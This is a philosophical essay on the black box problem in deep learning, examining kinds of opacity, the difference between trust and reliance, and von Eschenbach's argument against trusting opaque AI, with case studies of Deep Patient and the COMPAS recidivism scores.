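# The black box problem in deep learning and whether opaque AI can be trusted

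## What makes a neural network a black box, and how trusting differs from relying

Deep learning is a way of building computer systems that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. These systems, called deep neural networks, recognise images, translate and write text, and help doctors make diagnoses. Users can see what goes into a network and what comes out, and its owners can also record every number it computes along the way. But even the owners usually cannot say why those numbers lead to a particular answer. This is called the black box problem, because a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without understanding how it gets from one to the other.

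The problem matters most when the output has serious consequences. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who were considering deep learning to sort particle collisions. Their detector registers 600 million collisions a second, and the sorting procedure keeps only 100 of them. The new algorithms are faster, but nobody can reconstruct why they keep one collision and discard another, and some physicists called the change "a nightmare". Creel also reports that doctors decline to use diagnostic tools that give no reasons, even when the tools reduce error.

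Whether the doctors are right is as much a philosophical question as a medical one. In 2021 the philosopher Warren von Eschenbach argued that we cannot judge opaque AI systems trustworthy, because trust requires more than reliable results. Some of his opponents hold that people can rely on a machine but never trust it, while others hold that proven reliability is enough for trust. Still others want engineers to reveal how the system works or replace it, or think that trust should be placed in the people and institutions around it. Much of this disagreement arises because writers use "opaque" and "trust" in different senses.

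### How a network computes

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input, which for a photograph might be the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number from the layer before it by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. In the oldest and simplest version, the unit "fires" (outputs 1) if the sum exceeds a threshold and outputs 0 otherwise. These outputs go to the following layer, and the last layer gives the answer. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them is called deep.

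A modern neural network gets its weights from training, and nobody chooses them by hand or gives them meanings. Engineers decide how many layers and units the network will have and usually start it with random weights. A program then feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the correct one and computes the loss, a measure of the error. It works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This procedure is called gradient descent. After many repetitions the loss is small, training stops, and the weights stay as they are.

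A network small enough to do on paper shows what follows from this. It has two inputs, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. One hidden unit fires if x + y exceeds 0.5. A second hidden unit fires if x + y exceeds 1.5. The output unit fires if the first hidden unit's value minus the second's exceeds 0.5. There are only four possible inputs:

| x | y | x + y | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | First minus second | Output |
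|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The network detects when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The first hidden unit responds when at least one is on, the second responds when both are on, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. This description isn't stored in the network, which contains only six weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and −1) and three thresholds (0.5, 1.5 and 0.5). A person given only those nine numbers would have to work the description out.

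This task needs a hidden layer. Suppose a single unit with weights a and b and threshold t could do it. The unit must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t is at least 0. It must fire when only x is 1 and when only y is 1, so a and b are each greater than t. Then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires, wrongly, when both inputs are 1. The task therefore takes several units working together, and the weights and threshold of any one of them don't explain how the network gets its answer.

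A network's behaviour also doesn't determine how it works inside. In a second network, the first hidden unit fires if x − y exceeds 0.5, the second fires if y − x exceeds 0.5, and the output fires if their sum exceeds 0.5. The table of inputs and outputs is the same as before, but no unit in this network detects "both". The numbers in either network also don't determine what the inputs and outputs stand for, because people decide that. If x and y are the positions of two switches, the output might be a lamp on a staircase. If they are two witnesses' answers, the output detects disagreement.

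Working all this out took a table with four rows. Even a small black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and would need a table of roughly 10^236 rows. Following a single input through the network instead could also take too long. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need almost 32 years to use each of a billion weights once. Size alone is enough to cause this problem, and not only in neural networks. Nobody can take in a flowchart of five million yes-or-no questions, although anyone can follow one with five.

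More time to inspect the network would not solve the problem either. Creel points out that an observer who has the weights of a smaller network could trace how each of its thousands of units responds to a new image, and so predict how the network will classify it. The observer still would not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each unit contributed. This would be like having one row of the table above, filled in correctly, without the words "exactly one of the two".

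### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

Opacity is the lack of access to, or understanding of, how a system reaches its outputs. Much of the literature starts from Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification, whose three types the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) calls intentional, illiterate and intrinsic opacity. Opacity is intentional when somebody conceals the workings from the people the system affects. It is illiterate when the workings are open but only people with technical training can follow them. Intrinsic opacity comes from the nature of machine learning. Burrell, whom Creel quotes, attributes it to a mismatch between mathematics that optimises over a very large number of dimensions at once and people, who reason on a human scale and look for meanings.

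A product can have one of these sources of opacity without the others. COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Drawing on the work of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) note in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that COMPAS is a black box because a company owns it and restricts access, while its documentation suggests that it is not too complicated to understand. A judge could remove that kind of opacity by ordering disclosure, and a statistics course would remove the kind that comes from a lack of technical knowledge. Neither would help engineers who built a network with billions of weights and have every one of them on disk. The debate about trust is mainly about the opacity these engineers face.

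Burrell's classification suggests that a system can be opaque to some people and not to others. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who wrote about computer simulations, built this into his definition. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know some epistemically relevant element of the process at t. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements. By this definition, the two-input network was opaque to a reader who had seen only its outputs, but a few lines later it was no longer opaque to that reader.

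*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) sets two conditions for "knowing" the relevant elements of a computation, which it treats as the steps of a justification for the result. A person must have access to those steps and must also be able to survey them, that is, to check them all within the time and with the mental powers a human has. The paper's example of a process that meets both conditions is a machine-code program that prints "hello world", examined by someone who understands the processor. The owners of a large neural network have access to every step but can survey almost none of them.

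Creel argues that speed does not make a process opaque, contrary to Humphreys, who at one point described opaque processes as too fast for people to follow. Even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, yet anyone can check it afterwards in the logs. If a long computation were slowed until a person could inspect each step, the inspection would take longer than a lifetime. Creel also disagrees with the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who counts a model as transparent if somebody can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A program might have one short path that anybody could follow, such as one that ends immediately in an error message, while its other paths are too complicated to follow. Understanding why a system gave one particular output (local interpretability) is useful, but it is no substitute for understanding the whole model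 (global interpretability).

According to Facchini and Termine, most researchers who try to make AI more understandable tacitly hold a "received view" that opacity is an intrinsic property of the system, not relative to a person. On this view, a system is opaque because it is complex and does not compute with symbols that people can read. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that writers use "opacity" sometimes for a property of the AI and sometimes for the situation of the people who face it. Opacity seems better understood as relative to a person. The number of weights is a fact about the network, but it makes the network opaque only because human memory and lifetimes are limited. The received view is still partly right, since the largest networks are opaque to everyone.

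A system can also be clear in one respect and opaque in another. Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency. *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out, meaning the high-level rule that takes it from input to output. *Structural* transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. In the two-input network, "exactly one of the two" is the functional description, and how the hidden units divide the computation is the structural one. If a broken sensor reported y as 0 all day, only knowledge of the run would reveal it.

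Her cases from the sciences show that having one level does not guarantee the others. Cosmologists computed the same function with two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that had gone unnoticed in their field. They had known which algorithm they wanted, but not what the code did. Cosmic rays flip bits in the memory of telescopes that hang from high-altitude balloons, and reading the program would not reveal this. The scores that courts use to predict reoffending often draw on a defendant's earlier arrests. Where the police arrest people of one race more often for the same conduct, the bias is in the data, and the algorithm and the code can both appear unbiased.

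A deep network is opaque chiefly in a functional sense. It involves two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that the network learns. Engineers thoroughly understand the first, gradient descent, and can read the code that runs it, but they do not know the rule it found. A company that publishes its source code therefore discloses little about what its network does, even if it acts in good faith.

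The philosopher Florian Boge divides opacity another way. As Doboszewski and Elder summarise it, one dimension is *how* a network learns and the other is *what* it learns. If a network decides on loans, a mathematician could study how its weights settle during training without considering what the data describe. An auditor could remove the applicants' postcodes from the data, see the network's accuracy collapse, and conclude that it had been using postcodes, without knowing how the weights evolved. Research can therefore make progress on either dimension without the other, though a rejected applicant will mostly care about what the network learned.

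### Relying and trusting

These distinctions concern what people know about a system, whereas trust is an attitude towards it. Philosophers developed their accounts of trust with people in mind, and most of these accounts start from reliance, a weaker notion.

We rely on people, artefacts and nature. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the examples of a ticket seller, the door of a microwave oven and the tide. He uses the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition, by which relying on X to do something means acting on the supposition that X will do it. Richard Holton, whom Ferrario also quotes, observed that a person who relies on something happening need not believe that it will happen, but has to plan around the supposition that it will. A hiker with no other way home may rely on a bridge that she half expects to collapse. X does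 not have to know that anyone is relying on it. The tide does not know, and neither does a neighbour whose car, leaving at seven every morning, serves as someone else's alarm clock.

On the standard account, trust is reliance plus what Katherine Hawley called an "extra factor". Philosophers still use her term because they agree that this factor exists but not on what it is.

Annette Baier, whose 1986 paper set the terms of the modern discussion, distinguished trust from reliance by good will. She described trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will. A person who trusts gives someone else the power to harm something and counts on them not to want to. This explains why broken trust hurts in a particular way. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, contrast a friend who gives away a secret with a light bulb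 that does not work. The friend has betrayed us and owes us an explanation or an apology, while the bulb is only a disappointment and would be odd to resent. Whether a person feels betrayed or merely let down is a fair test of whether they had been trusting or only relying.

Russell Hardin argued that to trust someone is to rely on them in the belief that their interests "encapsulate" one's own. A shopkeeper who wants her customers to come back has a reason of her own to look after their interests, so they can trust her without supposing that she is fond of them. On this account, trust depends on good evidence about the other person's incentives.

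For Hawley, trusting people to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Her account copes well with cases where neither trust nor distrust makes sense. Durán and Pozzi give the example of a patient who neither trusts nor distrusts her physician to repair her car. She would not rely on him to do it, but saying that she distrusts him would be a criticism he does not deserve, because he never committed to repairing it.

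None of these accounts is generally accepted. Holton challenged the good-will view with the case of a confidence trickster. A swindler who tells a sad story to a kind stranger relies on her good will, but it would be strange to say that he trusts her, so relying on good will is not sufficient for trust. The commitment view handles this case better as long as the victim has promised nothing. If she has promised to post a cheque and the swindler waits for it, he is relying on a commitment too, and it is less clear how Hawley's account should classify this case. Ferrario adds other counterexamples. A frightened child trusts a parent without having assessed anyone's incentives or competence, which is awkward for accounts that make trust a rational calculation. Colleagues in a hospital or a law firm may trust one another because of their competence and good record, with hardly a thought for good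 will, which is awkward for accounts that make trust a matter of motive. Ferrario concludes that each account fits the cases its proponents favour and fails on others.

That leaves trust defined as reliance plus a further factor, without settling what the factor is. The choice of factor matters for machines because a network has a track record but, at least on the face of it, no good will and no promises to keep. Philosophers dispute whether any of these accounts applies to a network. An argument that people cannot trust an opaque system may succeed if trust requires one factor and fail if it requires another.

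Trust also differs from trustworthiness. Durán and Pozzi call trust an attitude of the person who trusts, and trustworthiness a property of the person or thing trusted. One often exists without the other. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification before a court convicted her of fraud. Her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know she was unqualified. People make the opposite mistake when prejudice about race, gender or class leads them to disbelieve a truthful witness. So a survey that finds that people trust an AI system measures their attitude and does not establish that the system is trustworthy.

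Reliability is also a property, but a less demanding one. Ferrario describes it as a system's ability to perform its intended function without failure, which engineers usually express as a probability over time. A system is reliable only for a given task under given conditions, so a thermometer that is reliable in a kitchen may be useless in a furnace. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Durán and Pozzi, for instance, sometimes write "reliance" for the property that makes someone fit to rely on, although "reliability" would distinguish that property from the act of relying.

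A person can be reliable without being trustworthy. A surgeon may have the best results in the country and also sell her patients' records. Her patients have good reason to rely on her surgical skill, but they shouldn't trust her with private information. It is much harder to say what trustworthiness would add to reliability in an AI system, and von Eschenbach's case against black boxes rests on a definition of trustworthiness that specifies what it adds.

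## Von Eschenbach's argument that opacity rules out trust

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, begins by distinguishing two senses of "trustworthy". In the first sense, someone is trustworthy if it would be fitting to trust them. An employer who checks a candidate's references before giving him the keys to a shop wants to know whether he is trustworthy in this sense, and she may consider his motives, interests, character, competence and past performance. In the second sense, someone is trustworthy if they respond well to being trusted. A teenager left in charge of the house may behave better than usual because his parents are counting on him. The argument about AI concerns whether trust would be fitting. That judgement usually comes first, since nobody can respond to trust before receiving it.

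### From competence to acting on someone's behalf

On this account, trust is a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. On a simple definition, B is trustworthy if A has good reason to believe that B is competent at X. People sometimes trust someone whose competence they know little about. Von Eschenbach treats most of these cases as ways to find out how competent the person is or to encourage them to live up to the trust.

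Von Eschenbach uses the example of a barista to show why competence isn't enough for trust. She fills orders accurately and quickly, so her customers have good reason to believe that she is competent. But as far as the coffee goes, trusting her is no different from merely relying on her. Following Baier and Hardin, he argues that this case lacks the vulnerability that makes betrayal possible. He therefore adds a second condition for A to trust B, which is that A must also have good reason to believe that B "would act in A's behalf", meaning that B would act for A's good and not betray A given the opportunity.

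A second example shows how strict this condition is. A man who is strongly committed to fighting climate change gives his broker money to invest. The broker is good at earning returns and will not steal, but he knowingly puts the money into fossil fuel companies and coal power plants. The client gets the return he hoped for, but he may still be justified in feeling betrayed, especially if the broker knew about his commitments. Von Eschenbach concludes that how and why B does X matter as much as whether B does it, and that A needs some insight into both before judging B trustworthy.

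### The argument step by step

Applied to neural networks, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is fitting for A to trust B to do X only if A has good reason to believe that B is competent at X and would act on A's behalf in doing it.
2. B acts on A's behalf only if B does X in a way, and for reasons, consistent with A's interests and values.
3. So A has good reason to believe that B would act on A's behalf only if A has some understanding of how and why B does X.
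4. Nobody understands how or why a deep neural network reaches its outputs.
5. So nobody has good reason to believe that a deep neural network would act on their behalf.
6. So it is not fitting to trust a deep neural network, however competent it is.

The weakest step is the third. Von Eschenbach presents it as a consequence of the second, but the second is about what it means to act on someone's behalf, while the third is about the evidence a person needs to believe that this will happen. People can have good evidence that something will happen without understanding how it comes about. Sailors used tide tables for centuries before Newton explained the tides. The paper's wording also shifts here, from having "good reason" to believe that someone will act on one's behalf to being "sure" of it, a stricter standard that hardly any human or machine could meet.

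Even if the argument works, it establishes only that people cannot judge an opaque network trustworthy, not that the network would serve them badly. By the argument's definition, whether B is trustworthy depends on A's evidence, whereas the more usual account makes trustworthiness a property of B. If the patients of Zholia Alemi, the unqualified psychiatrist, had good reason to believe that she was competent and on their side, she was trustworthy in relation to them by this definition, although she was a fraud. Likewise, an opaque network might serve its users' interests well without anyone having reason to think so. The argument is also compatible with using such a network, because von Eschenbach thinks people can have good reason to trust the experts and organisations that run it.

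### How much understanding trust requires

Von Eschenbach thinks that local interpretability, which means understanding why a system reached a particular decision, provides the understanding that trust in AI requires. He considers global interpretability unnecessary because a complete description of a network's inner processes would not tell us whether to trust it, just as complete knowledge of a person's brain would not tell us whether to trust that person. Someone who asks why a friend will look after her interests wants to hear about the friend's principles and motives, not neurons. Similarly, a patient who trusts her doctor has to know that the doctor is competent and has her interests at heart, but she doesn't have to study the biology behind the treatment.

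This makes the demand much more reasonable, but patients decide whether to trust a system before it diagnoses them, and the reasons for a particular diagnosis are available only afterwards. A good explanation of one diagnosis supports trust in the next only if the system works in much the same way both times. To know that, the patient needs either some understanding of the whole model or a long series of satisfactory explanations, which is a track record of reasons instead of results.

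A second difficulty is that the reasons for one decision can look harmless even when the pattern across many decisions does not. A defendant might learn that a program rated him high-risk because he is 22 and has two earlier arrests. Even if that explanation were accurate, he would have to look at thousands of other people's scores to find out whether the program makes more mistakes about people of his race.

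### Deep Patient

Von Eschenbach illustrates the gap between reliability and trust with Deep Patient, a neural network that processes medical records. He writes that it predicted future disease better than simpler algorithms or "human counterparts". He adds that because it is opaque, the researchers could neither learn from it nor tell patients what was contributing to their illness.

The system came from a hospital group in New York. In *Deep Patient*, Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) turned the records of about 700,000 patients into lists of 41,072 possible entries each. Most entries counted how often a diagnosis, drug, procedure or laboratory test appeared, and others summarised the topics of the doctors' notes. During training, a program blanked out some entries at random and adjusted the network until it could fill in the gaps. The researchers did not specify which diseases the network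 should detect. The network had three layers of 500 units, and the 500 values in the last layer served as a compressed description of the patient.

To predict diseases, the researchers used random forests rather than the network itself. A random forest is a standard method that combines the outputs of many decision trees. They trained one forest for each of 78 diseases on the compressed descriptions of 200,000 other patients. Then they tried to predict which new diagnoses each of a further 76,214 patients would receive in 2014, using records up to the end of 2013.

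Miotto and colleagues mainly measured the chance that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops a disease than to one who does not. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The average across diseases was 0.773 with the network's descriptions, 0.696 with the best of four simpler ways of compressing the records, and 0.659 with the raw records. The system did best on diseases such as diabetes with complications (0.907) and also did well on schizophrenia (0.853). Every method scored below 0.6 for high blood pressure and uncomplicated diabetes. Miotto and colleagues attribute this partly to counting laboratory tests without using the results. Doctors order tests for these conditions at routine check-ups, so the number of tests is weak evidence of who is ill.

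These comparisons were all between ways of representing the data. The researchers had a physician help choose the diseases, but they did not ask any doctors to predict which patients would fall ill. The paper therefore doesn't support the claim that Deep Patient did better than people. *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine*, a review from 2018, correctly describes the improvement as one over other methods.

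The same review reports that the system was more than 90 per cent accurate, which makes it sound more dependable than it was. Few patients develop any particular disease in a given year, so a program that always answered "no" would also be right most of the time. A stricter measure combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of cases that the system catches. On that measure, the network's descriptions scored 0.181 out of 1, about twice the score for the raw records but still low. A later study, *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, made a comparison closer to hospital practice. It covered 216,221 adults at two American medical centres, and its networks outperformed the predictive models that hospitals already used, though this was a comparison with other models, not with doctors.

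The philosophical argument doesn't depend on the Deep Patient example, because it is about what trust requires, not how well a particular system performs. But the example was meant to be a system of proven competence, with opacity as the only obstacle to trust. A patient could reasonably decline to trust Deep Patient just because of doubts about its competence.

Von Eschenbach is right that the system was opaque. Miotto and colleagues write that the features a network learns are "not easily interpretable". They planned to add a tool to help doctors understand what each prediction was based on, which would be the local kind of understanding von Eschenbach asks for.

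### COMPAS

His other main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. He takes his evidence of bias from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016 by the American investigative newsroom ProPublica. Its journalists used Florida's open-records laws to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, and kept only those of the 11,757 people whom officials had assessed before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth with public criminal records and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and 1 to 4 count as low. The journalists treated any score above 4 as a prediction of rearrest.

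They had two full years of information about 7,214 people. For black and white defendants the results were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Share of those not rearrested who had a higher score (false positive rate) | 44.85% | 23.45% |
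| Share of those rearrested who had a low score (false negative rate) | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Share of those with a higher score who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who stayed out of trouble were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated a higher risk. Yet a higher score meant roughly the same thing for both groups, since about six in ten of the people who received one were rearrested. Simple arithmetic explains how both can be true. If a higher score counts as an alarm, the false positive rate always equals a product of three ratios:

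false positive rate = (rearrested ÷ not rearrested) × (false alarms ÷ correct alarms) × (correct alarms ÷ rearrested)

For black defendants this is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or about 0.45. For white defendants it is 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or about 0.23. The first ratio depends only on the share of the group that was rearrested, 51 per cent of the black defendants and 39 per cent of the white ones. Suppose a new program's alarms were equally dependable for both groups, and it flagged the same share of future offenders in each. The second and third ratios would then be equal, but the false positive rates would still differ unless there were no false alarms.

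This complicates the idea of a program that acts on the public's behalf. Von Eschenbach writes that a risk score must respect equality and impartiality before the law. A high-risk label can be equally likely to be correct for each group even when the score wrongly labels people in one group more often. Which kind of equality the law should prefer is a moral question that access to the formula would not answer.

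COMPAS is also a poor example of the opacity of neural networks, because its opacity came from secrecy. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, the manufacturer, Northpointe, disputed ProPublica's findings but refused to share its calculations, calling them proprietary. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, point out that COMPAS is not a product of machine learning. By the company's description, it combines answers from a questionnaire into a few subscales and adds these up with weights for the defendant's current age and age at first arrest. Von Eschenbach acknowledges that this kind of opacity differs from that of a deep network.

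He is wrong to call the case less worrying because "we were able to understand the algorithm" and so identify the bias. ProPublica's journalists never saw the formula and found the disparity by comparing scores with later arrests. The case therefore counts against the third step of his argument, because people learned something important about whether the program respected their values without understanding how it worked.

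#### What the scores could not settle

They did not learn why the disparity arose. ProPublica also reported that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score after allowing for age, sex, earlier crimes and later rearrest. To calculate that figure, the journalists had to assume how COMPAS uses age, and they sorted defendants into three broad age bands. Rudin and colleagues tested the assumption by looking at the lowest raw score at each age. The person with that score should have no earlier record, so age should be almost the only thing affecting it. If the company's description were accurate, these lowest scores would lie on a straight line, but they lay on a curve that was steepest among the young.

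The researchers subtracted this effect of age and tried to predict what remained of the score. Adding a defendant's race barely helped, reducing the typical error of their best method only from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account. Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants. Even a crude rule that predicts rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under produces a false positive rate about ten percentage points higher for black defendants. That is about half the gap that the journalists found for COMPAS, though a rule that also counts earlier offences produces the full gap.

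*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) goes further and calls the newsroom's findings "not validated". That seems too sweeping for the error rates, which come from counts in public records, but it is a fairer description of the claim that race itself raises the score. Rudin and colleagues admit they cannot verify their own reconstruction either, because only the company knows the formula. Four years after the original article, experts were still guessing at an explanation the company could have provided by disclosing one page of formulas.

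Secrecy also harmed individuals. Officials denied Glenn Rodríguez parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He found the mistake only afterwards, and he could not get the decision changed because, without the formula, he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. His case is the best support that COMPAS provides for von Eschenbach's position. Rodríguez needed only an explanation of his own score, which error rates for thousands of defendants could not give him.

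#### Whether COMPAS was even competent

Like Deep Patient, COMPAS may not be competent enough for the question of trust to arise. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared its predictions with those of 400 online workers who had little or no experience of criminal justice. Each worker read short descriptions of 50 Broward County defendants, which included details such as age, sex and earlier offences but not race. The workers were right 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent. A formula using only two facts about each defendant did about as well as COMPAS, which used 137 according to the paper. The company, by then called equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items play no part in the risk score.

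Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found that the comparison had favoured the human participants, because the workers had learned after every prediction whether it was right, which judges rarely do. With the same defendants and the same feedback, the new participants were right 64 per cent of the time, close to the original result. The researchers then used three other sets of cases, and the algorithms were more accurate than people on all three. For predictions of violent crime, COMPAS was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for people who received feedback and 60 per cent for people who did not. Only 11 per cent of those defendants were rearrested for violence, though, so a prediction of no violent rearrest for every defendant would also have been right 89 per cent of the time.

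COMPAS therefore seems to predict better than untrained people under realistic conditions, but not very well. Von Eschenbach concedes that its errors made it deficient "even from a technical standpoint". So neither of his main examples is a system that has proved reliable and lacks only transparency.

### Fitting trust and actual distrust

Von Eschenbach, whose paper is subtitled "Why We Do Not Trust AI", claims that many people distrust AI because it is inscrutable. His argument, however, is about when trust would be fitting. People often trust without good reason, as Alemi's patients may have done, and they can also distrust without good reason. The survey figures he cites give levels of trust in several countries but do not identify a cause. People who tell a pollster they distrust AI may be worried about their jobs or dislike the companies that sell it.

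To show that opacity causes distrust, a researcher would have to compare people's attitudes to systems that differ in opacity but are otherwise alike. Opacity may still explain some people's distrust. Creel describes doctors who decline to use diagnostic tools that give no reasons, as they should if von Eschenbach's argument is right.

### Whether a record can show that someone acts on our behalf

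Von Eschenbach says that people consider past performance, among other things, when deciding whether to trust someone, and he allows that it can help to know how someone *typically* carries out a task. Records can show how a person typically acts. The broker's client could settle his worry by asking for a list of the shares he owns, without learning how the broker thinks. If ten years of statements listed no coal or oil shares, the client would have some reason to believe that the broker respects his wishes.

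The yearly return didn't show the client what the money had bought, but a list of investments would have. Much of what the paper calls "how" a task is done consists of further results, like the choice of investments, that an observer can check from outside. The racial disparity in COMPAS scores is another example.

A record is still limited evidence of loyalty, because it can reveal only the problems that people think to check for. The journalists in Florida looked for racial disparities because they suspected them, and a disparity that nobody suspected could have gone unnoticed in the same data. Someone who knows which factors a system uses has a better chance of spotting a problem that nobody thought to check for.

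Loyalty also concerns what a person would do if given the chance to betray. A treasurer may have a spotless record, but it is weak evidence of her honesty if she has never had sole access to the funds.

Some values concern the reasons for a decision. A judge who convicts guilty defendants because he despises their religion wrongs them, even if every verdict is correct, and someone who saw only the verdicts would never find out. The third step of the argument is plausible for values of this kind, because people need to know why the decision was made, but it is too strong as a general rule.

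### What transparency would reveal in a system without motives

The broker had reasons for what he did, and he knowingly ignored his client's views. A network that predicts disease from medical records has, as far as anyone knows, no attitude to the patients. If acting on someone's behalf requires motives, such a network apparently can't do it, and engineers who came to understand it completely would find that it has none. A network with two inputs and three units is already fully transparent, and it has no regard for anybody's interests. On this reading, the absence of motives rules out trust whether or not a network is opaque.

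Suppose instead that acting on someone's behalf only requires results that suit the person's interests and values. A network can meet that condition. But outsiders can test results, so they no longer need to understand how the network works, although understanding it may still be useful.

Von Eschenbach does not choose between these readings. He writes about people's motives and principles, but with technology he asks for an understanding of "why or how" the system reached a decision. The change is easy to miss because a "why" question can be answered with either a motive or a cause. Someone might cite a motive, saying that a broker bought coal shares because he wanted the commission. An engineer explaining why a network refused a loan might say that the applicant's postcode lowered her score, which is only a cause.

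His remarks about lending suggest a more defensible position between the two. He mentions loan algorithms that use postcodes in place of information the designers lack, which disadvantages minority communities. An applicant who learned that her postcode had decided her case would have a legitimate complaint, but she could not have learned this from the algorithm's record of predicting unpaid loans. On this view, transparency shows people which considerations an output depends on, and they can judge whether those are acceptable without supposing that the network has motives. But the applicant's complaint would then be against the lender that chose to use the algorithm. She could say that the lender had betrayed her trust, but it is doubtful that she could say the same of the network.

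## The view that AI can be relied on but not trusted

Several philosophers argue that trusting a machine is a category mistake, like asking what a number weighs. In their view, people can rely on AI, and some systems deserve to be relied on, but trust requires something that machines lack. They conclude that if a rejected applicant can feel betrayed by the lender but not by the network, opening the black box may do nothing to make the network an appropriate object of trust.

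Critics who hold this view object to the phrase "trustworthy AI". The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted it in its 2019 ethics guidelines and applied it to the technology itself, as well as to its makers and the wider system they work in. The phrase has remained in use, and *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, which reports on an expert workshop held by researchers in medical AI, lists trustworthiness as a key requirement and cites both the Commission's group and the World Health Organization.

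Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to read chest scans. The network marks a patient's scan as clear, and her doctor accepts the result. Six months later, a second scan shows a tumour that was already visible on the first. The patient has been seriously harmed, but it isn't obvious whether anyone, or anything, has betrayed her.

### Ryan's test

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, tests AI against three kinds of account. A rational account treats trust as a prediction, based on evidence, that someone will do what one needs. Affective accounts, such as Baier's, add good will, and normative ones add a commitment for which the person is answerable. Ryan breaks these accounts into five components and asks which of them an AI system could satisfy:

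| Component of A's trust in B | Rational | Affective | Normative | Can B be an AI system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is confident that B will do X | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A believes that B is competent at X | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A is vulnerable to what B does | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A may feel betrayed if B fails | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B has a particular motive | None needed | Good will | Commitment | No |

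The first three rows of the table raise few difficulties. Many people lack confidence in AI, as people once did in trains and telephones. Competence is a matter of engineering. As for vulnerability, AI affects even people who never chose to use it.

A computer that will not start, like a light bulb that does not work, disappoints us but does not betray us. Ryan borrows a more difficult example from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines riding in a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. His wife needs to get to hospital, so he orders the robot to drive through a red light. The robot refuses and resists his attempts to take the wheel. Tavani would feel let down, but he admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its program left it no freedom to do otherwise.

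In Ryan's view, AI systems also lack the motives that trust requires. On an affective account, the trusted person must be moved by the knowledge that someone is counting on her. Ryan argues that an AI system cannot be moved in this way because nothing matters to it. Engineers can program it to imitate concern, but not to feel any. On a normative account, the trusted person must be a suitable target of blame and able to judge when breaking a trust is right. For example, if a friend confides that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement, one ought to call the police. Ryan does not think that an AI system can carry this kind of responsibility.

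That leaves the rational account, which AI satisfies completely. Ryan's final step is to deny that this account describes trust at all. Without this step, he would have shown that people can trust AI in one of three senses. He supports this denial with an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour and plan around it, so on a rational account they trust him. If they know his motive, however, he can disappoint them but not betray them. Ryan concludes that they were only relying on him.

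The example is persuasive, but it is uncomfortably similar to the shopkeeper whose customers can trust her, on Hardin's account, because she wants their business. Hardin's account is based on incentives, but he did not think it covered machines. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, quotes him as saying that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover and serve his interests. For Hardin, I can trust someone only if they take my interests into account because those interests are mine.

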